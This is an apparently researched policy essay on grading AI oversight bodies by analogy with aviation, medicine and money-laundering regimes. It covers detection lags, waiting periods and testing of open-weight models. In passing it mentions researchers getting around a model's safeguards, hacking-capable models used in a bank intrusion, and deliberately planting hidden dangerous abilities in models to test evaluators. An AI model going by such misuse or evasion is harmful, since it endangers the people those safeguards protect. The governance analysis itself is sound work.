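On the day it suspended the policy, the FAA proposed a milder one. After officially notifying a Category 1 country of a reassessment based on identified risks, the FAA would change the country's rating to "Category 1*" to let the public know that the reassessment had begun. The asterisk would not mean that the FAA had found a safety problem, and it would not restrict any flights. The FAA would remove it when the reassessment ended and the country either kept Category 1 or fell to Category 2.

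The asterisk would restrict nobody until the hearing was over. That is fairer than the 2022 policy, which would have restricted a country before hearing its case, but it leaves the old gap in protection. An airline could start a new service to New York the day after its country got the asterisk.

Publicity might make an American airline hesitate over a new codeshare, and other governments could inspect the country's aircraft more often. The mark would also have given the scale its missing middle step. But many readers would take an asterisk on a safety rating as a bad sign whatever the footnote said, so airlines under a sound regulator could lose business over a suspicion that proved wrong. Passengers would benefit little, because few of them consult such lists.

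Under the proposal, the FAA can still act immediately in a particular case, by limiting flights and codeshares or changing a category, when the available safety information justifies it. The freeze would be discretionary instead of automatic, so officials would have to defend it each time against the pressure they had complained of in 2022.

Comments closed on 16 September 2024, and the FAA appears not to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Its latest published list, from April 2025, contains no asterisks, so Mexico, despite its open findings, has the same rating as Canada. The FAA's 2013 policy on inactive countries remains in force.

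### Counting the approvals

A simple calculation shows how much an early freeze could achieve. Suppose a regulator's oversight suddenly weakens and other countries go on accepting its approvals as before. Then:

approvals issued under a stale grade = approvals per month × months until restrictions begin

Suppose the regulator issues one approval every three months, and foreign assessors audit it every 36 months. If the decline is equally likely to begin at any point between audits, the next audit comes 18 months later on average. Going from audit to downgrade takes another six months, roughly as in Mexico's current case.

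| Scheme | Months to notice | Months of procedure before restrictions | Total months | Approvals issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular audits, restrictions after the full procedure | 18 | 6 | 24 | 8 |
| Regular audits, freeze as soon as auditors report serious failings | 18 | 0 | 18 | 6 |
| Risk signals noticed within three months, immediate freeze | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Freezing approvals at the audit saves only two of the eight, because most of the delay comes before then. Noticing problems earlier saves another five. The FAA tried to do both in its 2022 policy.

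More frequent audits could do the same in principle, but they would be expensive. Even with an immediate freeze, assessors would have to visit every six months instead of every 36 to bring the average down to one approval through audits alone. ICAO audits far less often than that, managing about 14 audits a year for 187 countries.

These are averages, and a particular case can be much worse. If oversight weakens the day after an audit, the first scheme takes 42 months and lets through 14 approvals. Even the fastest scheme has about a 63% chance of letting through at least one approval before the freeze, if approvals come at random times and average one every three months.

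The formula counts approvals that deserve a second look, and many of them will be harmless, because a weak regulator can still certify a safe airline. Real regulators also tend to decline gradually, so early approvals are probably safer than later ones.

### The cost of false alarms

A risk signal will sometimes flag a regulator that is doing its job. The FAA had 80 entries in Category 1 in April 2025. Suppose that four of those authorities begin to weaken in a given year, and that the signals catch three of them within three months but also flag eight of the 76 sound ones. The FAA would then impose 11 freezes, eight of them by mistake.

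At four approvals a year, a mistaken six-month freeze delays two sound approvals, so the eight mistaken freezes delay 16. The three correct freezes each let through one doubtful approval instead of the eight allowed under the slow scheme, so together they prevent 21. The fourth weak regulator goes unnoticed until its next audit. On these invented figures, the early freeze looks worthwhile because the sound approvals are only delayed, while a doubtful one could lead to a crash.

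The balance between doubtful approvals prevented and sound ones delayed depends heavily on how often regulators weaken. If only one weakens in a year, and the signals detect it, the freeze prevents seven doubtful approvals but still delays about 16 sound ones. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out this balance for the FAA's five groups of signals, such as how many high-scoring countries later failed an assessment.

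A mistaken freeze can also last much longer than six months. If a freeze had begun with India's 2021 review, Indian airlines would have waited about 18 months to learn that their regulator had passed. Their competitors could have taken the new routes, just as American Airlines gained traffic while Mexico was in Category 2. A deadline for the FAA's decision would reduce this harm, and the 2022 policy should have had one.

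A less obvious drawback is that people may stop raising the alarm. After Khan told his parliament about the doubtful licences, PIA lost its European flights for more than four years. Another minister with similar doubts could reasonably decide it is safer to keep quiet. FAA officials might also hesitate to send warnings if each one would halt an ally's new flights. Both reactions would lengthen the time to notice a problem, the part of the lag that an early freeze most depends on.

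Matching the response to the strength of the evidence could limit the damage. A weak signal, such as several inspectors resigning, could lead to a request for records and a day of unplanned remote checks, which would place little burden on a sound regulator. The freeze could wait until those checks found a real failing. If they took a month, the lag in the fastest scheme would rise from three months to four, and the average number of doubtful approvals from one to one and a third.

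## Which AI oversight bodies could be graded, and on what?

The aviation and medicines schemes grade authorities that issue something other countries use, such as an aircraft certificate or a factory inspection. Governments have set up many AI oversight bodies since 2023, but few issue anything like that. Most test models or collect documents and leave the release decision to the developer. These bodies give other countries no approval to recognise, so what a grade could cover depends on each body's powers.

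### Who can require information, test or block

The table shows what the main bodies could do in late 2026.

| Body | Require information? | Test before release? | Block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, backed by fines | It can demand access to a model, but developers don't need its approval | It can seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No | Yes, by agreement with the developer | No |
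| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer submits the model | No |
| Chinese authorities | Yes | Yes, for services with significant public influence | Apparently, by withholding clearance for the service |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, on safety plans and incidents | No | No |
| International network of institutes | No | Only in joint exercises | No |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the office can request information and access to a model for evaluation, and require the developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that this last power is for serious cases. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the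 EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can evaluate a model directly if the developer's information is insufficient or if a panel of scientific advisers raises an alert.

The EU's AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU. But the office does not have to approve each model, so a developer that hears nothing from it may go ahead.

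CAISI is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All of these agreements are voluntary. An executive order in June ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

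Other parts of the US government may have stronger powers. Mills also reports that in June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. If that is right, the government can restrict where a model goes, but granting an export licence does not mean it has found the model safe. In September two senators proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

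The UK AI Security Institute tests what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards hold up. But it has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes. If it finds a serious problem, it can publish the finding but cannot make the company change the model.

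Chinese authorities come closest to approving releases. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026) presents CAISI's agreements as a step towards China's practice of reviewing models before release. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes centralised rules that focus on national security and provide for security assessments and inspections of influential generative AI services. Because the rules apply to services, a Chinese clearance may not cover what people abroad could do with the same model's weights.

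American states mostly require disclosure. The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They add that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, so the government's checking is probably weaker than the companies' disclosure for now.

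The same lack of power is common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues mapped 20 jurisdictions, leaving out the US and China. Eleven had a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six were in binding law. However, an auditor who looked only at statutes could underrate a government's influence. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues, for example, that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

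### Grading the tests instead of the approvals

Although CAISI and the British institute approve nothing, other governments could rely on their test results. South Korea's first WHO listing covered laboratory testing but not the approval of new medicines, and a listing for AI could be just as narrow. It might certify that an institute's tests of hacking ability are sound and leave each government to decide what to allow. If the institute lost the listing, governments that relied on it would repeat the tests or ask the developer for more evidence.

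Assessors would also have to consider an institute's other duties. NIST (2026) states that CAISI "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. Such advocacy is normal for a government agency but awkward for one that tests American companies' products. Thailand separated its airports from its aviation regulator for a similar reason.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because foreign assessors can't judge how well an institute follows its method if they can't see the method. The White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published the framework a month later. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a detailed hacking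 test could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass.

### A proposal to certify countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest existing proposal, which predates most of these powers. It suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies, based on whether they had put international standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

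They sketched standards under which each country would license three things:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations
- the companies that train such models
- data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips

The scheme would create the approvals that most countries lack today. The first threshold is now far too low for frontier models. California's law starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the first threshold as algorithms improved.

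Participating countries would enforce the scheme by banning imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified. Governments usually struggle to agree on punishing a rule-breaker, but here the punishment would be automatic unless they agreed to stop it. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others might follow.

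Aviation divides the work the same way, with ICAO auditing and authorities such as the FAA restricting access. Trager and colleagues also borrow ICAO's practice of helping weak states, and go further by letting a small country ask their proposed organisation to monitor its AI companies directly. The country itself would impose any penalties.

Airline accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a huge increase in passengers. This has been cited as evidence that such audit systems work, but it is weak evidence because aircraft, engines and navigation also improved enormously over those 75 years.

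### What the money-laundering lists add

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, and its members evaluate one another. FATF assessors check a country's laws and judge whether its system achieves 11 defined outcomes. Trager and colleagues want to do the same for AI, which would make it harder for a government to earn a certificate with a well-written law that it doesn't enforce.

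FATF publicly lists countries with weak systems. Those on its "grey list" have committed to correcting strategic deficiencies within agreed periods, under closer monitoring (FATF, 2026). The "black list" is for the worst cases. In February 2026 FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to the grey list and asked both to improve their supervision of high-risk institutions, reporting of suspicious transactions and information on who owns companies (*FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea*, 2026). FATF announced that it removed Algeria and Namibia in June after visits to both countries.

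The grey list resembles the middle category that the FAA abolished in 2000, but it is more informative. The public can see what a country's serious failings are and that it has agreed to a plan to fix them. An AI regulator could get a similar listing for, say, failing to follow up incident reports. But like the FAA's old category, the listing would apply only after assessors had found the failings.

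Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Governments evidently respond to FATF's lists. But the figure measures compliance and does not show that criminals laundered less money.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares three existing systems for monitoring risky activity and finds FATF's the closest match for oversight of how people use AI models. It argues that FATF's system copes with evasion only because countries evaluate one another and share financial intelligence. The system also depends on banks, which check their customers and report suspicious transfers. A company that runs a closed model can do a similar job because every request passes through its servers. The analogy is weakest for open-weight releases, because nobody is in the bank's position when people run downloaded weights on their own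 computers.

### Would rival powers accept it?

Trager and his co-authors raise several serious objections to their own proposal. The major powers all want safe aviation, and none of the nuclear powers wants more countries to have the bomb, but their interests in AI differ more. Some governments might also use an audit to learn what a rival's companies can do. The proposal therefore has home regulators inspect the companies, while international auditors examine only the regulators.

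This arrangement protects secrets but weakens the audit. PIC/S auditors follow inspectors through a factory. Auditors who are not allowed to see a frontier model could check an evaluator's paperwork but would struggle to tell whether the evaluator had missed something. Trager and colleagues also expect that some useful standards will require knowledge that leading countries refuse to share.

Trade restrictions are harder to apply to software than to aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether the designer of a washing machine used an AI model from an uncertified country. The authors accept that export controls would have to develop before they worked well for AI.

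Friendly countries could instead form a club and set standards among themselves. They would share more information and could start sooner, but countries outside the club would have less reason to respect the results. PIC/S is an encouraging precedent, since it started as a European club and now has members on several continents. But a club that excluded the United States or China would leave out one of the two countries where companies build most of the leading models.

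Later writers have been more doubtful about global agreement. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that sees control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. They also cite Chatham House researchers who think meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. That may be realistic, but a scheme meant to prevent such a crisis would need to start before it.

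Some proposals and negotiations for international AI agreements continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026). Its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, which is very different from auditing regulators. European officials were also looking towards a global deal after the US midterm elections, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

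Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close the gaps in their own laws without first agreeing on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Closing those gaps first also seems right for grading, because a country needs a regulator with real duties before anyone can assess how well it performs them.

### ICAO's eight elements, applied to AI

ICAO's eight critical elements are general enough to describe almost any safety regulator. The table shows one way to apply them to AI oversight bodies, with an estimate of what auditors could check today.

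| ICAO element | What an AI regulator would need | Could auditors check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | A law that lets it demand information, examine models and stop a release | Yes, by reading the law |
| 2. Specific regulations | Rules on which models need testing, with which tests, and what counts as failing | Partly: they can check that rules exist, but there are no agreed pass marks |
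| 3. State system and functions | Clear duties, independence, and enough money, staff and computing power | Yes, from budgets, staffing records and rules on appointments |
| 4. Qualified staff | Evaluators able to test frontier models, including models whose safeguards someone has removed | Partly: they can watch evaluators work, but there is no agreed qualification |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Written test methods, reliable software and secure access to models | Partly: the institutes' network has published some good practice |
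| 6. Licensing and approval | A recorded decision on each release, based on the regulator's own checks | No: there is no agreed standard for a model that is safe to release |
| 7. Surveillance | Repeat tests after release and a working system for incident reports | Partly: they can inspect the records, but countries define incidents differently |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action that gets known problems fixed, with penalties if necessary | Rarely: few regulators have the power, and there is no agreed standard for an adequate fix |

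The biggest problem is the lack of pass marks. Schwab and colleagues found 16 kinds of check in the provisions they studied, from safety tests to audits and certificates. Most provisions named a check without specifying a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure. Only two called for tests of how much a model helps people do things they could not do otherwise, although this is the obvious thing to test for biological weapons. AI auditors have no international minimum like the one ICAO auditors can compare a pilot's licence with.

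Ninety of the 136 provisions allowed or required self-assessment, and only 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party. An auditor would therefore often be grading how carefully a regulator reads a company's account of its own tests. The FAA had a similar arrangement with Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX.

Incident records would also be hard to compare. Schwab's team cite research showing that California and the EU use different categories of harm. Two equally careful regulators could therefore report different numbers of incidents for the same model.

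Qiao and colleagues carried out something close to a trial audit, using public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for reducing risks and controlling deployment. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for recognising each other's certification, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

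The study warns against reading its results as a ranking, and because it covers only public documents, it can't show whether evaluators are any good. Still, the countries did better at writing rules than at carrying them out, as ICAO has found in aviation. An audit scheme launched today could properly examine only elements 1 and 3, so a government could earn a good grade with just a law and a budget. Until auditors can test the other elements, it would be safer to publish a separate result for each element and no total.

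### Do institutes get the same result from the same model?

Government AI institutes have worked together in an international network since 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

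Members have held three joint testing exercises:

- **November 2024:** they tested one model, compared how differences in method affected the results, and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.
- **February 2025:** they examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes.
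- **July 2025:** they tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

These exercises are useful, but they are weak evidence that two institutes would reach the same verdict on a model, because the members' aim was to improve their methods. They presented the findings of the first exercise as lessons about testing, not as conclusions about the model. The UK AI Security Institute describes the aim of the third as working towards common best practice. The members also studied differences in method closely, which suggests that an institute's result may depend partly on how it runs the test.

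The network has since reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations and published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), with steps for running an evaluation, tracking its results and finding its errors. The document is the closest thing to a shared standard for element 5. But two institutes could follow the same steps, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

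A better check would copy the proficiency tests that medical laboratories take, in which every laboratory gets the same samples and the organiser knows the right answers. An AI test's organiser could train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability, mix them with harmless ones and see which institutes find the dangerous ones. Without the harmless models, an institute could get full marks by flagging everything.

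Suppose a good institute finds 80% of the dangerous models and a weak one finds 50%. The table shows how often each would be misjudged.

| Test | Weak institute passes | Good institute fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous models, pass mark of 4 | 19% | 26% |
| 20 dangerous models, pass mark of 14 | 6% | 9% |

Five models with abilities planted by an organiser are too few to grade a regulator fairly, but 20 would work fairly well. Aviation regulators can't be tested this way because nobody can send the same faulty airliner to dozens of authorities, and crashes are too rare to check most regulators' grades. AI regulators could be easier to grade than aviation regulators in this respect. The main doubt is whether planted abilities are as hard to find as those that arise by accident or that a developer is trying to hide.

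China is not a member of the network, so its authorities, which come closest to approving releases, would take such a test only if the members invited them and they agreed.

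## Could a downgrade come before an irreversible AI release?

The main argument against relying on downgrades for open-weight AI is short:

1. A downgrade stops other countries from accepting a regulator's future approvals.
2. In aviation and medicine, it also limits the harm from past approvals, because someone can stop the flights or recall the product.
3. Nobody can recall published weights or stop everyone who has a copy from using them.
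4. A downgrade after a dangerous release therefore protects people only from the next one.

If this is right, the downgrade has to come before the developer publishes the weights.

### Would a downgrade even stop the next release?

An airline needs British permission to serve London, but model weights cross borders without an import check. If Britain stopped accepting another country's approvals of open-weight models, a developer in that country could still publish its next model at home, and people in Britain could download it the same day. The downgrade would influence the developer only if the developer had something to lose abroad, such as customers for its hosted service or government contracts.

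Countries could close this gap by agreeing in advance that a developer may not publish weights until partner countries have recognised its home regulator's approval. A downgrade would then block publication under the law of the developer's home country. No government appears to have adopted such a rule, but the calculations below assume that it is in place.

Downgrades can still do some good without a recall. India approved more inspectors under the threat of a downgrade, and a government that repaired its AI regulator under similar pressure might prevent a bad release before any downgrade happened. An AI regulator could also retest models it had already approved, as Thailand did with its airlines. If it found a dangerous model, it couldn't retrieve it, but it could tell hospitals and banks to stop using it.

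Other industries can only partly undo their mistakes. The FAA normally lets existing flights continue after a downgrade, and a drug recall can't retrieve tablets that patients have already taken. But the authorities get another chance to intervene with each flight and each new batch of tablets. Someone who has copied a model's weights can run them for years without dealing with the developer again.

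### Can anyone take a published model back?

Some of the best recent evidence comes from a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, published in November 2026 by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. The chairmen compared the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

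A downloaded AI model is harder to locate than a radio on a phone mast. The chairmen point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

A developer that gives away its model's weights has no list of customers to warn, unlike a drug company recalling a batch of tablets. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models, but they told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

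A willing company can still remove a model. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take about six months, and said it could switch away from most of the others. But the chairmen warn that removing the models once they are entrenched would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want the government to support American alternatives, so DoorDash's estimate is probably better evidence, though it comes from only one company.

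Criminals have no reason to cooperate with a removal. The committee cites public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, neither DeepSeek nor any government could have switched it off. The attack might still have succeeded without that model, using other models or an ordinary hacking tool.

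In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, was preparing to publish GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model afterwards. The model's licence requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer it to others as a service, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026). This requirement covers a few very large companies, which are easy to find anyway.

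Practical limits remain after a release. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Many people will therefore use the model through a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering it. Such an order would inconvenience casual users much more than a well-funded criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

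Published weights can also become more dangerous after release. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so anyone with enough money, data and skill could have tried something similar. Few people could match Z.ai's work, but a regulator that approves a fairly weak model is also approving a starting point for stronger ones.

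So people can remove a published model from many places, but not from the people most likely to misuse it.

### Adding a wait to the calculation

A waiting period between approval and publication gives other countries time to discover that the approving regulator has weakened. Suppose that the regulator's oversight weakens today, it keeps approving models at a steady rate, and each developer has to wait a fixed time before publishing. When the downgrade comes, it blocks new approvals and every approved model whose wait has not finished. The number that get through is:

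exposed releases = rate × max(0, lag − wait)

The rate is in approvals per month, and the lag is the detection lag in months. The "max" makes the result zero instead of negative when the wait is longer than the lag.

The table uses four approvals a year and gives each exposed release an independent 2% chance of causing serious harm. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. For n exposed releases, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

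| Detection lag | Wait | Exposed releases | Chance of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | None | 8 | 15% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 7 | 13% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 4 | 8% |
| 3 months | None | 1 | 2% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 0% |

A three-month wait stops only one of the eight releases if the downgrade takes two years, but all eight if other countries can complete the downgrade in three months. A government that adopts a wait without improving detection would therefore delay every developer and gain very little safety.

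The zero in the last row is too low because real lags vary. If half of all declines take one month to detect and half take five, the average is still three months, but in the five-month cases developers can publish for two months before the downgrade. That exposes an average of two-thirds of a release in those cases, or one-third across all cases. The wait therefore has to be long enough to cover the slow cases.

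The 2% risks may not be independent either. If a regulator's tests can't detect a particular danger, the regulator may miss it in several models. The chance of any harm could then be lower than 13%, but several models could cause harm at once.

### How quickly do outsiders test models now?

Government institutes have recently tested several Chinese open-weight models, and the dates give some idea of how long a release would have to wait. The institutes assessed models, not regulators, so their tests cover only part of what a downgrade would need.

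| Model | Available or announced | Weights public | Outside assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | – | 16 June 2026 | US, finished 8 July | 22 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Planned by 27 July | US and UK, published 23 July | 4 days before the planned date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | US, published 17 September | 20 days after the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | Japan, published 30 October | 63 days after the weights |

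The dates for GLM-5.2 come from CAISI (2026), the American testing centre. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI's results identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026). By then, the model had been available to download for two months.

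Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it did extra safety tests. The American assessment took almost five weeks from the announcement, and the Japanese one took 11. A three-month wait would have been long enough for both, if the institutes had had the access they needed during that time.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the encouraging case. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service 11 days before it planned to release the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it in that time. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows that a model can be tested before its weights are released, even without a treaty.

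However, the institutes could run only some of their evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The UK AI Security Institute planned to run its usual, fuller tests only after the weights were public.

### Recognition that expires

Other countries could recognise an AI regulator for a fixed period, after which recognition lapses unless they renew it. WHO's first listings work this way, but they last five years, which would be much too long for AI.

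If recognition expired, a regulator that postponed its assessment past the expiry date would lose it, whereas under most of the existing schemes it would keep its old grade. Other countries also wouldn't have to accuse the regulator of anything, because they had only agreed to accept its approvals until that date.

Suppose recognition lasts a year, a regulator weakens at a random time during that year, and the assessors always notice at renewal. With four approvals a year and a three-month wait between approval and release, the weakened regulator approves a little over one release that happens before renewal, on average. If recognition lasts six months, the average falls to a quarter of a release.

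Frequent assessments would take a lot of work. The international network of AI institutes has ten members, so assessing each one twice a year would take 20 assessments. ICAO does about 14 audits a year, though each is much larger. A sound regulator could also lose its recognition because the assessors were late, and the developers it oversees would have to wait through no fault of their own.

Routine renewal is the weakest point. If assessors fall behind, governments will want temporary extensions, and refusing one to a powerful country would be as awkward as downgrading it. After a few extensions, the expiry date would have little effect.

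### A freeze on notice

A freeze like the one the FAA tried in 2022 would stop a regulator's new approvals from taking effect as soon as other countries told the regulator they intended to reassess it. For open-weight models, the freeze would also have to cover approved models still in their waiting period. Otherwise, a developer that heard about the reassessment could publish its model's weights the same day.

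A freeze still depends on someone noticing a problem at the AI regulator. Its best evaluators might leave, it might suddenly spend much less time on each model, or another institute might be unable to reproduce its results. Nobody has tested how well these signs predict bad approvals.

False alarms would delay good models, and a three-month delay matters more in AI than in aviation because a model can soon fall behind its competitors. A developer could lose most of a model's commercial value while its regulator proved its own competence.

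The design is weakest when officials hesitate to send the notice, because a developer can upload a model in a few minutes. A freeze without a waiting period would therefore give very little protection.

### A wait before approval takes effect

The developer could offer the model as a hosted service during the wait, so that customers could use it and testers could study it. If someone found a serious problem, the developer could change the model or switch it off.

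A limited release also gives software owners time, if they use it well, to fix flaws before criminals have similar tools. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but the argument for giving defenders time is reasonable.

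A three-month wait would delay every open-weight developer, including those under excellent regulators. With four approvals a year, the release delays would total 12 months for each year of approvals. Most of that delay would prevent no harm, since most models would be safe and most regulators sound.

Theft is the main weakness of a waiting period. If someone steals and publishes the weights during the wait, nobody can take them back, and a longer wait gives thieves more time. The wait also helps only if testers get access and someone is checking the regulator. Otherwise, the dangerous model will still be released, three months later.

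### Lower grades for releases that someone can reverse

Countries could also limit what each grade allows, as WHO does with its listings. An AI regulator with a full grade might approve open-weight releases, while one with a lower grade could approve only hosted models, or open-weight models below a set level of ability.

This matches the level of trust to the harm a mistake could cause. If a weak regulator wrongly approves a hosted model, the developer can withdraw it. Assessors might also lower a grade sooner if the developer could still sell hosted access, because the downgrade would hurt its business less.

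American policy currently exempts open-weight models from pre-release testing, even though companies cannot withdraw them after release as they can closed models. Xinhua (新华网, 2026) reports that a June executive order lets the government examine certain AI models in the 30 days before release, but the testing framework the government disclosed to companies in August covers only closed models. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions as its sources for the decision. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also describes American open-weight models as exempt.

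The exemption may make sense if American open-weight models are much weaker than the closed ones. Xinhua also reports that the government might review open-weight models later if their abilities jump, but a review after a model's weights are published would come too late for that model.

A grade limited to hosted models would burden developers that depend on open release and the people who use their models. For example, a hosted model is of little use to security teams whose code and vulnerability reports cannot easily leave their own systems. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that open-weight models can help such teams.

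The limit on ability is the hardest part to set. GLM-5.2 became GLM-5.3 through further training, so a model could test below the limit and later be trained well above it. Testing how capable a model could become with further training is much more expensive than testing it as it is.

Hosted access isn't fully reversible either, because a company that closes an account can't retrieve the outputs the user already has. The House chairmen cite federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities.

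### Testing by a second body

The other designs all depend on someone noticing that a regulator has weakened. A second institute could test the model directly and might catch a dangerous one even if everyone still trusted the first regulator.

Suppose a weak regulator finds half of the dangerous models it tests, and a good second institute finds 80%. Out of ten dangerous models, the regulator misses five, and the second institute finds four of those, so one gets through. But this assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. If the regulator also misses everything the second institute misses, two get through.

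Shared methods make this worse. The institutes in the international network are agreeing on common testing methods, which helps them compare results but may also lead them to overlook the same things. The second institute should therefore use at least some tests of its own, and run them before seeing the first regulator's conclusions.

Few institutes can do this work, so the second test would be expensive and might become a bottleneck. It would also require a developer or a government to share a valuable model with foreigners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the unpublished US testing framework bars companies from sharing models with other governments.

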